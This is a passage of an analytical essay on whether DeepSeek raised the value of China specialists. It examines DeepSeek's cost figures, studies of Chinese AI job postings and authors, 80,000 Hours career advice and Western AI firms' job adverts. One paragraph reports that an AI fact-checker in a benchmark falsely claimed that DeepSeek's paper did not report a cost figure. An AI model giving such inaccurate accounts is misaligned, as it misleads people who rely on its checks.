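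Checking whether the figure was plausible didn't require knowing Chinese either. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) starts from a standard rule that a model needs about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. For V3's 671 billion parameters, that gives 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek reported. General formulas then give 2.9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. The dollar totals differ more, $2.9 million in the paper and $5.6 million from DeepSeek, because they assume different prices for computing.

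Reading the number correctly therefore took some machine-learning knowledge, but mostly it took reading one more sentence. AI tools don't always do that. In *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a test of automated research systems, an AI fact-checker examined a claim that V3 had used "2,788M" chip-hours. It corrected the figure to 2.788 million, catching a thousandfold error that the human reviewer had passed. But its response also falsely stated that outsiders had made up the $5.6 million figure and that DeepSeek's paper didn't report it.

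Knowledge of China matters for a different question, which is how much DeepSeek had spent in total. According to the Jamestown Foundation, High-Flyer had said it put more than 1 billion yuan into two computing clusters by 2021, and a Chinese business newspaper reported in July 2024 that its first investment in DeepSeek might come to another 3 billion. The total is about $550 million, roughly a hundred times the famous figure, and a careful reader of the Chinese press could have added it up six months before the crash.

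The number of chips is harder to establish because there is still no public count. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed that DeepSeek could use more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. At a closed meeting of Chinese researchers and investors on 26 January 2025, which Schneider and colleagues translated, participants said this was "definitely not reality" and put the total at 10,000 older chips and perhaps 3,000 H800s. They had reason to understate the number, since a larger one would imply that DeepSeek had broken export controls.

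### Epoch AI's study of job postings

Companies can keep their plans quiet, but their job postings have to describe the work. For *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) of Epoch AI collected the open postings on the websites of DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba in June 2026. They looked for the skills, equipment, places and customers that each posting named.

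A ByteDance job posting asked for someone to speed up its models using CUDA, Nvidia's software, so the company must still use Nvidia chips to run models. Another ByteDance posting gave priority to people who had worked with the Chinese chips Ascend and Cambricon. In a third posting, Z.ai boasted that it had trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips, but that model has 16 billion parameters, perhaps a tenth to a hundredth of the size of Z.ai's largest. Wu and colleagues conclude that Chinese companies often use domestic chips to run models but rarely use them for the main training of large ones.

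DeepSeek was hiring for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and MiniMax and Moonshot also advertised jobs that involved building or buying data centres, so a start-up that previously rented all its computing power may soon own some. Z.ai recruited mainly people to sell to businesses and government bodies, while MiniMax and Moonshot recruited marketers, and one of DeepSeek's 47 advertised jobs was in sales.

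The largest difference from American companies was in experience. American postings required an average of 5.5 years, and Chinese ones 1.6. The Chinese average counts postings with no stated requirement as zero, which exaggerates the gap, but among postings with a stated number the averages are still 5.5 and 3.4 years. Chinese jobs were also less concentrated in one city. Beijing appeared in 63% of Chinese postings, while about 85% of American ones were in San Francisco.

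This is good work because the evidence is hard to fake and the conclusions are modest. A company gains little by advertising for skills it doesn't need. The postings give no quantities, though, so they can't show how close a company is to doing without Nvidia. Wu and colleagues also looked for evidence on whether Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, which matters a great deal for export controls, but found none either way. The study needed some Chinese and a good deal of technical knowledge, because even a translated posting that mentions CUDA is only informative to a reader who knows that CUDA is Nvidia's software.

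### The Hoover and Stanford study of DeepSeek's authors

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), political scientist Amy Zegart and graduate student Emerson Johnston asked who had built DeepSeek's models. They searched OpenAlex, a free database of research publications, for all 223 people named as authors on the company's first five papers. They found 211 of them, and past or present employers and universities for 201.

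Of those 201, 111 (55%) had held only Chinese affiliations, and 49 (24%) had been at an American institution at some point. Most of the 49 had spent a single year in the United States, and 15 authors were there in 2025. A core group of 31 people had worked on all five papers. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution (2026) published an update covering seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions.

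The design is sensible, and it uses public data to answer a question that most commentators had answered by guessing. But the percentages look more reliable than the data behind them. In a database of this kind, it is hard to tell whether two papers by "Wei Zhang" have the same author, because many different Chinese names have the same pinyin spelling. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) checked OpenAlex against the publications of 900 Chinese scholars and found that OpenAlex often credited one person with the work of several. *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn, 2026), a user's report from May 2026, describes the same kind of mistake, in which a researcher with a Chinese name shared a record with a biomedical scientist.

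The study seems to contain such errors. It lists Liang Wenfeng among people who moved back and forth between China and the United States, yet the interview ChinaTalk translated describes him as unusual among fund managers for his purely local background. The American affiliations include Boston Children's Hospital, a fuel cell manufacturer and a charity for infants. Some of these may be real, but OpenAlex more likely merged DeepSeek's engineers with strangers of the same name.

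When the database merges two people into one, it usually adds a foreign employer to somebody who never left China, so the true share of home-grown researchers is probably above 55%. It also split 87 of the 900 scholars into two or more people, which could hide a real stay abroad. Despite these errors, the data still show that China can train such researchers at home. The finding that America trains them and then loses them is much less certain, and it matters more for policy. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) draws on both findings in urging the United States to compete harder to keep foreign researchers.

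Zegart and Johnston also concluded that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than people thought, with an average of 61 publications each. Merged records would inflate that number too. Liang told Waves that the V2 team consisted mostly of new graduates, doctoral students and people a few years out of university, and the job postings in Epoch's study are consistent with that. Someone who knew the company would have questioned the average before publishing it. The researchers could do the whole analysis without knowing Chinese, and they needed knowledge of the company mainly to notice when the data were wrong.

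### What translation software can replace

The argument against paying for any of this expertise is that a company may not need someone who reads Chinese. DeepSeek publishes its papers in English, and AI can now translate a Chinese article into readable English within seconds.

For plain reading, machine translation has largely removed the need to know Chinese. In 2019, Ding wrote in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* that Chinese outlets translated important Western AI news within a day or two, while English speakers had nothing similar for Chinese news. He was translating Chinese articles by hand to fill that gap. By January 2025 even China specialists were using software, and Schneider and colleagues machine-translated 31 technical points from the closed meeting about DeepSeek. Nobody would now have to wait twenty months for an English version of Liang's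 first interview.

Somebody would still have to know that the May 2023 interview was worth reading. It was with an obscure fund manager, at a time when dozens of Chinese companies were announcing language models. Choosing the article is now most of the work. Ding summarized ten recent Chinese articles in ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* in July 2026 and asked readers to vote on which he should translate in full. One explained why a developer of DeepSeek-V2 and other young researchers had moved to large technology firms.

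Public facts about companies are also getting easier to collect. An AI agent can collect and translate 1,600 job postings, and could probably repeat Epoch's study if asked. It is less likely to come up with the idea for the study, or to notice that Liang never worked in America. As this initial research gets easier, a person who can recognise a wrong answer becomes more valuable to a company.

Unpublished information about Chinese AI companies is still hard to get. In the spring of 2026 Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, joined American and British writers and researchers on a nine-day tour of these companies. His article *ChinAI Mood* (2026) lists eleven laboratories, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance's Seed. Several told the visitors how they divide their computing power. Some used three chips for experiments for every one used for the main training and one for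 later stages, while others gave about half of their computing power to research. They also disagreed about open models. Some thought it pointless to release a model of more than a trillion parameters because hardly anyone can run it, while others thought they had to release one to be taken seriously. This disagreement weakens a common belief in Washington that Chinese companies open their models because the government wants them to.

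Relying on relationships for information also has drawbacks. Xu's hosts spoke privately, so he doesn't name the companies behind these facts and readers can't check them. When Moonshot published the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 that July, nobody outside the tour could tell whether Moonshot had been one of the sceptics. The group also chose not to ask about smuggled chips, because they did not want to be "naughty guests". People who depend on invitations may avoid the questions that governments most want answered.

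Chinese language skills mattered less on the trip than one might expect. The researchers, mostly in their mid-twenties, could discuss technical matters in English fairly easily, and some of the visitors were new to China. In *Eight Days in China*, Matt White, a technology executive at the Linux Foundation, credits his access that same month to years of contact with Chinese developers, including hosting them at a conference for PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use. Well-connected engineers may therefore have the scarcest of the five kinds of expertise as often as China specialists do.

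There is less evidence on policy knowledge. Software can translate a regulation or look up how many companies hold a certificate, and the certificate in the Jamestown analysis would probably no longer mislead anyone who asked a good AI system about it. But software can't read discussions that officials never publish, and institutions still send people to find out in person. For *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), three contributors to the Asia Society's China centre went to Shanghai for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference and reported on computing, safety and governance.

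Technical testing never depended much on translation. Testers need to know how to build a fair test and get the best performance out of an unfamiliar system. Engineers with these skills are scarce, and an employer who wants to know how dangerous a Chinese model is would hire one before hiring someone who reads Chinese.

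## When an expert becomes more valuable

People who think DeepSeek made China specialists more valuable may mean that it raised their pay, the demand for them, or their marginal value. Pay is what an employer offers for the work, and demand is the number of paid posts and the amount of commissioned work. Marginal value is the good one more person would do in a field, given the people already in it. Much of the public argument about careers in this area comes from people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe, so marginal value here means how much one more specialist would reduce that risk.

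Pay and demand for experts can be high even when their marginal value is low. Suppose a hedge fund had hired an analyst in the autumn of 2024 to read the Chinese business press, and the analyst had seen what Liang Wenfeng's interviews implied. The fund could have bet against Nvidia and made a large profit on 27 January 2025. But the money would have come from other investors, and no company or government would have built, tested or regulated a model any differently. Or suppose an AI company pays a specialist a large salary to write a weekly briefing that managers enjoy but never act on. That job counts towards demand, but its marginal value is close to zero.

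An expert can also do a lot of good without earning anything. For example, a volunteer might translate a Chinese safety rule before a negotiation, leading an official who reads it to drop a pointless demand. Pay can even rise while employers hire fewer people, as might happen if stricter security checks disqualified half the candidates.

How much an expert adds also depends on who would otherwise have had the job. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a list of jobs for people who want to do as much good as they can, gives "direct high impact" as a reason to apply for a senior post in China research at RAND, an American research institute. That description may be fair, but whoever gets the post adds only the difference between their work and the runner-up's, which may be small if there are several strong applicants.

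### The argument in five premises

The argument that marginal value has risen since DeepSeek needs five premises:

1. The capability gap between Chinese and American models narrowed.
2. More important decisions now depend on facts about Chinese AI.
3. Establishing those facts takes China specialists.
4. China specialists are scarce.
5. The people who make the decisions use what specialists find.

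If all five are true, one more specialist should be worth more than before.

The gap narrowed after 2023, though perhaps not after R1. Much of the change in January 2025 was in what people outside China believed. This shift in belief may be enough to support the argument, because officials and investors act on the gap they think exists.

A smaller gap between Chinese and American AI would make facts about Chinese AI matter more. Washington had little need for a policy on Chinese open-weight models when few Americans wanted to use them. But a decision about China may not depend on a specialist's findings. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government systems fifteen days after R1 came out, and a general distrust of Chinese software would have been reason enough.

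Some of the facts, such as DeepSeek's training cost, don't take a China specialist to establish.

The argument also concludes that specialists have become more valuable, but its premises about specialists, scarcity and use describe only the present. If specialists were just as scarce in 2023, and officials ignored them just as often, the whole increase in their value would have to come from the decisions becoming more important. And if many people took up the subject after R1, specialists are less scarce than they were, which would tend to lower their value.

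### A formula with diminishing returns

A simple formula sets the larger stakes against the more crowded field:

marginal value ∝ (stakes × tractability) / number of people already working

The value of one more expert is roughly S × T / N. S is the stakes, meaning the harm that better decisions about Chinese AI could prevent. T is tractability, or how far extra work changes those decisions. N is the number of people in the field, and dividing by it reflects diminishing returns, since the first people take the most useful tasks. The formula is exact if every doubling of the field does the same amount of good, so that growing from 100 people to 200 achieves as much as growing from 200 to 400. The total good is then S × T × ln N, and its derivative, S × T / N, is the gain from one more person.

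All the inputs in this table are invented.

| Case | Stakes | Tractability | People | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Stakes rise by 50%, field doubles | 1.5 | 1 | 200 | 0.75 |
| Stakes rise by 50%, field grows by 20% | 1.5 | 1 | 120 | 1.25 |
| As above, but officials listen 20% less | 1.5 | 0.8 | 120 | 1 |

For the same rise in stakes, an additional specialist is worth 25% less if the field doubles and 25% more if it grows by a fifth. If tractability stays the same, an additional specialist becomes more valuable when the stakes grow faster than the field and less valuable when the field grows faster. The last row shows that a modest loss of influence can cancel the gain.

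The formula is too crude in that it uses one number for the whole field. A hundred new translators would barely affect the value of one more person who can test a model's hacking skill. For plain reading, machine translation works like adding a huge number of readers. It would make more sense to apply the formula to each kind of expertise separately.

The formula also overstates the value of the first few people. A lone specialist without strong supervision and policy connections may change nothing, however few others there are. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk argued for more research on China in *War Between the US and China* (2022), an essay on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. One commenter asked where such researchers could find that supervision and those connections.

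Finally, some work on China could do harm, but the formula's result can be negative only if tractability is negative. A well-meaning person could damage relations by acting alone, or help bring about a compromise that somebody then abuses.

### What 80,000 Hours has advised since 2018

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism, advises people on how to do good with their careers. It named China specialists as a priority career path in February 2018. In *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, it wanted as many as 10 to 20 people in the movement to develop serious expertise over the next few years. Its breakdown of the minimum of ten adds up to only nine, with four people on AI, two on biological risks, two on foreign relations and one on another area. Each would need at least three years studying or living in China. 80,000 Hours thought 30 or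 more people should seriously try the path to produce that many experts. It rated the path "Recommended."

A later review, which covers only work on AI, has two versions. *China-related AI safety and governance paths* describes the field as of 2021, and 80,000 Hours updated *China-related AI safety and governance* in 2026. The two differ less than one might expect after DeepSeek.

| | Earlier version | 2026 version |
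|---|---|---|
| Rating | "Sometimes recommended — personal fit dependent" | The same |
| People working full-time on China–Western coordination on AI | About 100, as of 2021 | The same |
| Evidence of Chinese interest in safety | Mainly a 2020 survey of 49 researchers, official principles and a 2021 article | Mainly rules from 2023, a 2025 government framework and a 2025 dialogue in Shanghai |
| Chinese companies to consider | Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, RealAI | The same four, plus DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, SenseTime and Z.ai |
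| Citizenship | Career paths sorted by who can follow them | A separate section on when it matters |

The rating is lower than in 2018, but the 2018 guide covered a wider subject, so the drop doesn't show that 80,000 Hours had become less enthusiastic about China.

Most of the new facts concern tractability. The earlier version included a survey in which 71% of the researchers thought concern about AI safety in China was moderate and only 6% thought it significant. The 2026 version has stronger evidence. The Chinese government's 2025 framework acknowledges the danger that people could lose control of AI, and Chinese scientists at the Shanghai dialogue agreed that some current systems can already undermine their makers' safety measures. 80,000 Hours also mentions a new association of leading Chinese institutions, which Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, treat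 as China's AI safety institute. They expect the way it handles domestic problems and geopolitical tension to shape discussion of frontier risks in China and abroad. 80,000 Hours still calls the problem only "somewhat tractable" and remains highly uncertain about it.

The revision contains much less about the stakes. Both versions describe China's AI research as "prominent on the world stage and growing". The new one lists DeepSeek as a possible employer but doesn't include the smaller gap among the reasons to choose the path. One reason in the old version is relevant to the gap, though. According to power transition theory, conflict becomes more likely when a challenger catches up with the dominant country, especially if the challenger is dissatisfied. 80,000 Hours notes that scholars dispute the theory. If the theory is right, a smaller gap makes coordination more necessary and probably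 harder.

Some of the additions make the path less attractive. The 2026 version warns that someone who joins a Chinese AI company to make it safer might only speed it up. Z.ai, Huawei and SenseTime are under US trade restrictions, so working for one of them could make it harder to get a US security clearance later.

China's new models affect the advice in one place. In *Experience with an emerging power (especially China)* (2026), 80,000 Hours compares countries a person might specialise in and puts China far ahead of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates because it has its own frontier models. That is a reason to choose China over another country, but it doesn't show that specialising in China is worth more than it was in 2018.

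### How many people already work on it

The estimate that around 100 people were trying to improve coordination between China and the West is weak because it rests on two guesses. 80,000 Hours guessed that fewer than 1,000 people worked full-time on AI governance, and that fewer than 10% of them worked on this coordination. These guesses imply fewer than 100 people, which 80,000 Hours restated as "around 100".

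The 10% is based on an October 2021 count at two organisations, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Partnership on AI, where three of 60 staff (5%) worked on China. Using 5% would put the total below 50. The two organisations were hand-picked, and even if the 60 staff had been a random sample, the true share could have been anything from about 1% to 14%.

The number of experts also depends on who is counted. *AI Safety in China* (2023), a forum post, gives a rough guess of 10 to 20 people with AI safety jobs inside China, most of them expatriates. That leaves out the analysts in Washington and London. 80,000 Hours' figure leaves out people who study Chinese AI to compete with it, and engineers who test Chinese models. Those people belong in the count if the question is whether anyone can tell a minister what Moonshot is doing.

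80,000 Hours had seen more people exploring the area since 2018, but it gave no new estimate in 2026, so nobody can say which row of the invented table is closest to the truth. Its skills guide suggests that the number of newcomers is small, since "only a few people" 80,000 Hours knows of have seriously tried to gain this experience. The guide also reports, in nearly the same words as the 2018 guide, that groups working on existential risk "struggle to find" altruistic people who understand both China and the problems they work on. Those employers do face a shortage, but they want a rare combination of knowledge and motives. A company or ministry that doesn't need altruistic candidates has many more people to choose from.

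### Four conditions for a large impact

Both versions of the review contain the same four conditions for doing a great deal of good on this path:

- The person is in a position to influence key decisions about AI when the time comes to make them.
- The person has the judgement and expertise to influence those decisions for the better.
- Advanced AI has large potential harms or benefits.
- Problems of international coordination are solvable but would not solve themselves.

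80,000 Hours thinks it somewhat unlikely that all four will hold at once, so it expects the typical person on this path to have little impact. It still recommends the path because the impact could be very large if they do all hold, and because people can use their knowledge of China elsewhere if the plan fails.

A smaller gap most clearly affects an expert's chance of being in the right position. If Chinese models matter to more decisions, someone who understands them could be useful in more meetings, and those meetings come sooner. A person who starts learning Chinese now may still be too late. 80,000 Hours estimates that an English speaker needs about 18 months of full-time study to learn the language.

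The gap has no direct effect on a person's judgement. It might make it harder to predict which expertise will be useful, since the companies worth knowing changed between 2023 and 2026. The gap also has little effect on whether advanced AI is dangerous or beneficial overall, although it raises the chance that some of the danger will come from a Chinese model.

Having similar models could make coordination between two countries easier or harder. Both may see that neither can win outright, and so be readier to make a deal. Or each may think that one more push will put it ahead. 80,000 Hours says the problem could be unsolvable if, for example, being in the lead brings large benefits.

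Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four conditions has an independent 50% chance of holding. All four then hold about 6% of the time. If a smaller gap raises the chance of being in the right position to 75%, the total rises to about 9%. Expected impact rises by half, but more than nine people in ten still achieve little. If the smaller gap also cuts the chance that coordination is solvable from 50% to 33%, the total falls back to about 6%.

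### What effective altruists argued before and after DeepSeek

Before DeepSeek, the movement's advisers and funders disagreed about how much China mattered. In its 2023 advice on AI governance careers, 80,000 Hours expected the US federal government to be the most important player and mentioned China only as one of several others that might offer opportunities. In *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See*, published that December, Julian Hazell of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, listed twelve kinds of people he wanted to attract to the field. They include a chip engineer, a lawyer, an economist and a biologist, but no China specialist. The closest is an American national security expert with experience of treaties. But *Some talent needs in AI governance* lists China as one of the four areas in which the research organisation Rethink Priorities hoped to hire.

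*We interviewed 15 China-focused researchers on how to do good research* (2022) began from the observation that many people who wanted to enter the field felt confused about which skills to learn first.

R1 did not set off a debate about careers. The EA Forum's *China* page lists twelve posts from between R1's release and 16 May 2025. Judging by their titles, they cover the AI race, a possible treaty, Taiwan, Chinese press coverage and fish welfare, and none is about whether more people should specialise in China. A question about whether America should develop human-level AI before China drew 52 comments. Some interest in learning about Chinese AI continued, and volunteers who had run a six-week discussion group in 2023 published an updated reading list, the *China x AI Reference List*, in 2025.

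The nearest thing to a case for more expertise came from a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the risks of AI. In *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* (2025), a member collected confident predictions that had aged badly, including a claim that China had neither the resources nor any interest in competing to build human-level AI. The member complained that people had planned campaigns to slow American AI on these assumptions and had not reconsidered them. If so, somebody who could have corrected the assumptions in 2023 would have been very valuable. But the member asked readers only to update their beliefs, not to hire or become specialists.

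The replies show that a specialist could have settled some questions but not others. One reader accepted as fact that people had wrongly thought Chinese AI too far behind to matter, and that they had expected the companies to be secretive when they chose to be open. But the reader considered the further claim, that China would never join a slowdown, only the poster's theory. Another reader thought the old predictions were mostly sound, since China did lack computing power and was following the American companies.

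Others argued over whether China was "racing" at all. Garrison Lovely, a journalist whose writing the post had criticised, proposed that a government is racing if it does something dramatic, such as gathering large amounts of computing power into projects that it owns or contracts. A specialist can't decide what the word should mean, but could watch for that kind of action. Another commenter wrote that people could have spoken up about DeepSeek in the weeks between V3 and R1, but asked "what would this have accomplished?"

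Specialists get more support when the question is what the Chinese leadership wants. *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture* responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had warned that China would use AI to impose a worldwide dystopia. The writer, who claims no expertise, suspected that Aschenbrenner was treating China as a copy of the Soviet Union and asked experts to step in. A commenter who had lived in China for ten years had lost count of the confident mistakes people made about it, and doubted that anyone could untangle them without something like a degree in Chinese studies.

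The same commenter suggested that there is a limit to what specialists can do, because national policy-making in China is opaque to almost everyone outside its upper levels. Experts may often be able to show that a claim about Beijing's plans has no basis, but much less often be able to say what the plans are.

In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery argues that China is not going to invade and topple the United States, so Americans exaggerate how much depends on winning. If he is right, knowing who is ahead is less valuable. Knowing whether a Chinese model that anyone can download is safe would lose much less of its value, because an accident or criminal use could happen without a hostile government.

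The strongest objection is that much of this research may go unused, and it predates DeepSeek. The commenter who asked Schneider about supervision also thought it plausible that the median think-tank paper has about zero impact. 80,000 Hours reported in 2023 that several experts expected much AI governance research to prove useless. In the formula, this means that tractability is low for most work and high for a few papers that reach the right person. The average is then a poor guide to what a particular newcomer will achieve, which depends far more on whether they work for someone who has a decision to make.

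An expert on Chinese AI can help by testing other people's plans. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* asks how a proposed treaty against superintelligence would fare given China's political incentives, an angle it describes as relatively neglected. Treaty designers need this check whichever country is ahead, but they have more reason to ask for it when China could break the treaty within months.

Ten months after R1, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, published another list of needs. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), lukeprog, who leads its AI governance team, asked for people to start projects that barely existed, including better ways for countries and companies to defuse a crisis and technology for checking that countries keep to AI treaties. China expertise is again not on the list, which is openly incomplete. But a crisis line between Washington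 and Beijing only works if somebody in Beijing will answer it, so a founder would soon need a colleague with working relationships there. The list is less encouraging for someone who plans to write general reports on Chinese AI.

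## Demand at AI companies and research institutes

Anthropic's job advert *Geopolitics Analyst, Policy* (2026), posted on 27 January, offered $265,000 to $295,000 a year for someone with at least seven years' experience to follow AI in rival countries. Few other adverts from Western AI companies come as close to describing a China specialist.

The analyst would join Anthropic's national security policy team and track rivals' computing power, energy supply, models, funding, recruitment and government policy, partly by reading foreign-language technical papers and company accounts. Anthropic's leaders would use the results to set company policy. The analyst would also brief government officials and congressional staff. Anthropic preferred people who had covered technology or Asia for a bank, consultancy or hedge fund and had contacts in American national security circles.

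An analyst in this job would have an unusually good chance of reaching decision-makers. But the officials they briefed would be hearing from a company with its own views on what those officials should do. Anthropic says one aim of the team's work is to make sure that "the U.S. and other democracies survive and thrive" as AI advances.

Anthropic published two versions of the language requirement. One lists strong Mandarin among the qualifications, with reading as the most important skill. The other requires applicants to be good at using Mandarin-language research tools and sources but lists reading Mandarin only as "a strong plus", so someone who relied on translation software could plausibly meet it. In both versions, Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they lack some of the qualifications, so Mandarin was never strictly required.

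### What other companies advertised for

AI companies want to know what Chinese rivals charge, how good the rivals' models are, and whether anyone in China is attacking or copying the companies' own models. To find this out, they mostly advertise for people other than experts on Chinese AI.

OpenAI's job advert *Head of Competitive Intelligence* is for someone with at least 15 years' experience to follow rivals' launches, prices and funding, and to help OpenAI's salespeople answer customers considering a competitor. The job pays $347,000 to $385,000, and the advert doesn't mention China. Chinese companies publish their prices, so the harder task is predicting whether customers will switch. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported in July, the month Kimi K3 came out, that businesses were still paying Anthropic's premium prices despite a backlash over cost. To explain why, OpenAI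 would need someone who understood American customers.

Engineers can judge the quality of a Chinese model by running it. On 25 July, nine days after Moonshot unveiled K3, Google DeepMind's job advertisement *Researcher, Frontier Strategy and Governance, DeepMind* (2026) asked for a doctorate in computer science or equivalent experience, but did not ask for knowledge of any country. Google DeepMind's *Intelligence Lead, Security & Privacy, GenAI* (2025), which advertised an 18-month post advising research teams on threats to the company, did not ask for a regional specialist either.

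Security teams have more use for Chinese speakers. Anthropic's job advert *Technical Scaled Abuse Threat Investigator* is for someone to catch people who distil its models, run networks of fake accounts or commit fraud. Data analysis and programming are essential, and fluent Mandarin or Russian is an advantage. This makes sense because an investigator finds a network of accounts by noticing that they behave alike, and may need the language only to work out who runs them. Anthropic's *Technical Influence Operations Threat Investigator*, for a specialist in covert propaganda, also counts Mandarin, Russian, Farsi and Arabic as an advantage. Distillation is now one of the seven kinds of harm covered in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist/Engineer, Model Threat Defense* was for scientists and engineers to defend against it.

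Microsoft was the only one of these companies to require Mandarin for an analyst or investigator. Microsoft's *Threat Context Analyst* (2025) advertised a role at the company's Threat Analysis Center in October 2025, and Microsoft's *Threat Context Analyst* (2026) advertised the same role the following August. The analyst would read Chinese social media and press reports and write about influence campaigns, hacking and hostile uses of AI. The job calls for expertise on China, but mostly on propaganda and cyberattacks, and an analyst could do it well without knowing how Moonshot trains its models. Microsoft may have advertised again because it wanted another analyst or because it hadn't filled the first post.

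Two OpenAI posts are not China jobs, though they could be mistaken for them. The *National Security Lead* would work from Singapore, Tokyo or Sydney with friendly governments in Asia and follow export controls, among other things, but China does not appear in the advert. The other post was for a Mandarin speaker in Singapore to sell to start-ups.

| Post | Chinese language | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|
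| Anthropic, Geopolitics Analyst | Expected in one version, a strong plus in the other | $265,000–295,000 |
| Anthropic, Scaled Abuse Threat Investigator | A plus | $230,000–290,000 |
| Microsoft, Threat Context Analyst | Required | $95,000–153,200 (New York) |
| OpenAI, Head of Competitive Intelligence | Not mentioned | $347,000–385,000 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Strategy and Governance | Not mentioned | $156,000–228,000 |

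The salaries don't suggest that these companies pay extra for knowledge of China. Anthropic's fraud investigators, who don't need Mandarin, could earn nearly as much as its Geopolitics Analyst. Microsoft required Mandarin and paid the least, though its post was also the most junior. Anthropic paid its Geopolitics Analyst more than its *Geopolitical Intelligence Analyst*, a security post that covered threats to its staff and offices, had no language requirement, and paid $175,000 to $220,000. But the security post required only five to eight years' experience, which could explain much of the difference.

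### One post among hundreds

Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, studied the leading companies' open roles for Epoch AI in early March 2026, when Anthropic was still advertising for its Geopolitics Analyst. Sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's open roles and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 open roles in chip design were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 open roles. A single China role would be about 0.14% of that total.

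The study doesn't mention any job devoted to Chinese rivals. It also found that neither company was hiring salespeople in China. Multinationals usually learn about a country partly from their staff there, but these companies have to learn about China in other ways.

Anthropic's *Join our team* gives a similar impression, listing the Geopolitics Analyst post beside four posts for dealing with state and local governments in different parts of the United States. By July, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to stop users from building weapons or causing other serious harm with its models.

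An advert shows that a company was willing to pay for a skill, and roughly how much, but not whether it hired anyone. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one listing may produce one hire, ten hires or none. The Geopolitics Analyst advert had come down by 31 March, which could mean that Anthropic filled the post or changed its mind. Adverts also leave out people who learn about China for a company in other ways, such as consultants, or engineers who keep up with former classmates in Beijing. 80,000 Hours thinks that American and British AI companies may rarely advertise China policy jobs, but that someone with the right background might be able to create one after joining.

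A handful of posts from 2025 and 2026 can't show that DeepSeek changed demand. That would require searching the same companies' old careers pages, say from January 2024 and January 2026, using one definition of a China post. The search would need to compare shares as well as numbers, because the companies have grown so fast. As an invented example, a company might have had one China post among 200 vacancies in 2024 and two among 700 in 2026. The number of posts would have doubled, which helps a China specialist looking for work. But their share would have fallen from 0.5% to 0.3%, which suggests that the company cares no more about China than it did.

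OpenAI's job adverts allow a small comparison over time. In *Threat Investigator, Influence Operations*, which was online by September 2024, three months before DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI wanted someone who spoke another language, "ideally Chinese or Farsi". It later sought a technical abuse investigator who ideally spoke Chinese, Arabic, Farsi or Hindi. The current version of that advert, *Technical Abuse Investigator*, no longer mentions languages and lists distillation among the fields of expertise. OpenAI kept the same four languages in a separate advert for an investigator with at least ten years' experience.

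OpenAI therefore wanted Chinese speakers before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek, and nothing in these adverts suggests it wanted them more afterwards. Its newer interest is in people who can spot distillation. This is one team at one company, but the other adverts also suggest that better Chinese models have mainly given companies new work for engineers and investigators.

### Employees with ties to China

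On 19 September 2025 Yao Shunyu, a physicist who had worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resigned from Anthropic. Yao (2025), in *My infant year as an AI researcher*, attributed about 40% of the decision to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", above all a public announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". Yao believed that most people at Anthropic would disagree with the phrase, but saw no way to stay. The other 60% involved internal matters that Yao couldn't discuss. Ten days later Yao joined Google DeepMind.

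Other accounts simplify Yao's reason for leaving. Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026), one of a set of profiles of Chinese AI researchers, attributes the departure to Anthropic's stance. It also distinguishes this Yao from the Yao Shunyu who works at Tencent. Confusion between people with the same name made some of the data on DeepSeek's authors unreliable.

One resignation is weak evidence of a wider problem, and Yao stayed in the American industry. But it suggests that a company can undermine its own efforts to understand Chinese AI. Anthropic was willing to pay nearly $300,000 for someone to explain Chinese AI to Washington, while its public language about China helped to drive away a researcher who had studied at Tsinghua, the Beijing university where Z.ai began. Yao's job was to improve Claude, but people with that background can often tell colleagues things about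 Chinese laboratories that analysts wouldn't find in documents.

Employers also screen people out. Microsoft checks the passport of the person it selects as Threat Context Analyst, because the work supports government customers, and it prefers applicants with an active security clearance. Anthropic lists a Top Secret clearance as an advantage for its threat investigators, along with fluent Mandarin and familiarity with the region's culture. 80,000 Hours reports growing scrutiny in the United States of people with close ties to China, even in some jobs that don't require a clearance. It suggests that Chinese people think carefully about this before trying to become China analysts at American think tanks.

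The ideal candidate for such jobs would know China very well and have few connections there. Some people fit that description, such as Americans who studied Chinese at university, but the companies compete with the government for them. Anthropic's Geopolitics Analyst post was more open, with no citizenship or clearance requirement, and Anthropic said it would make every reasonable effort to get a visa for the person it chose.

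### Think tanks, nonprofits and newsletters

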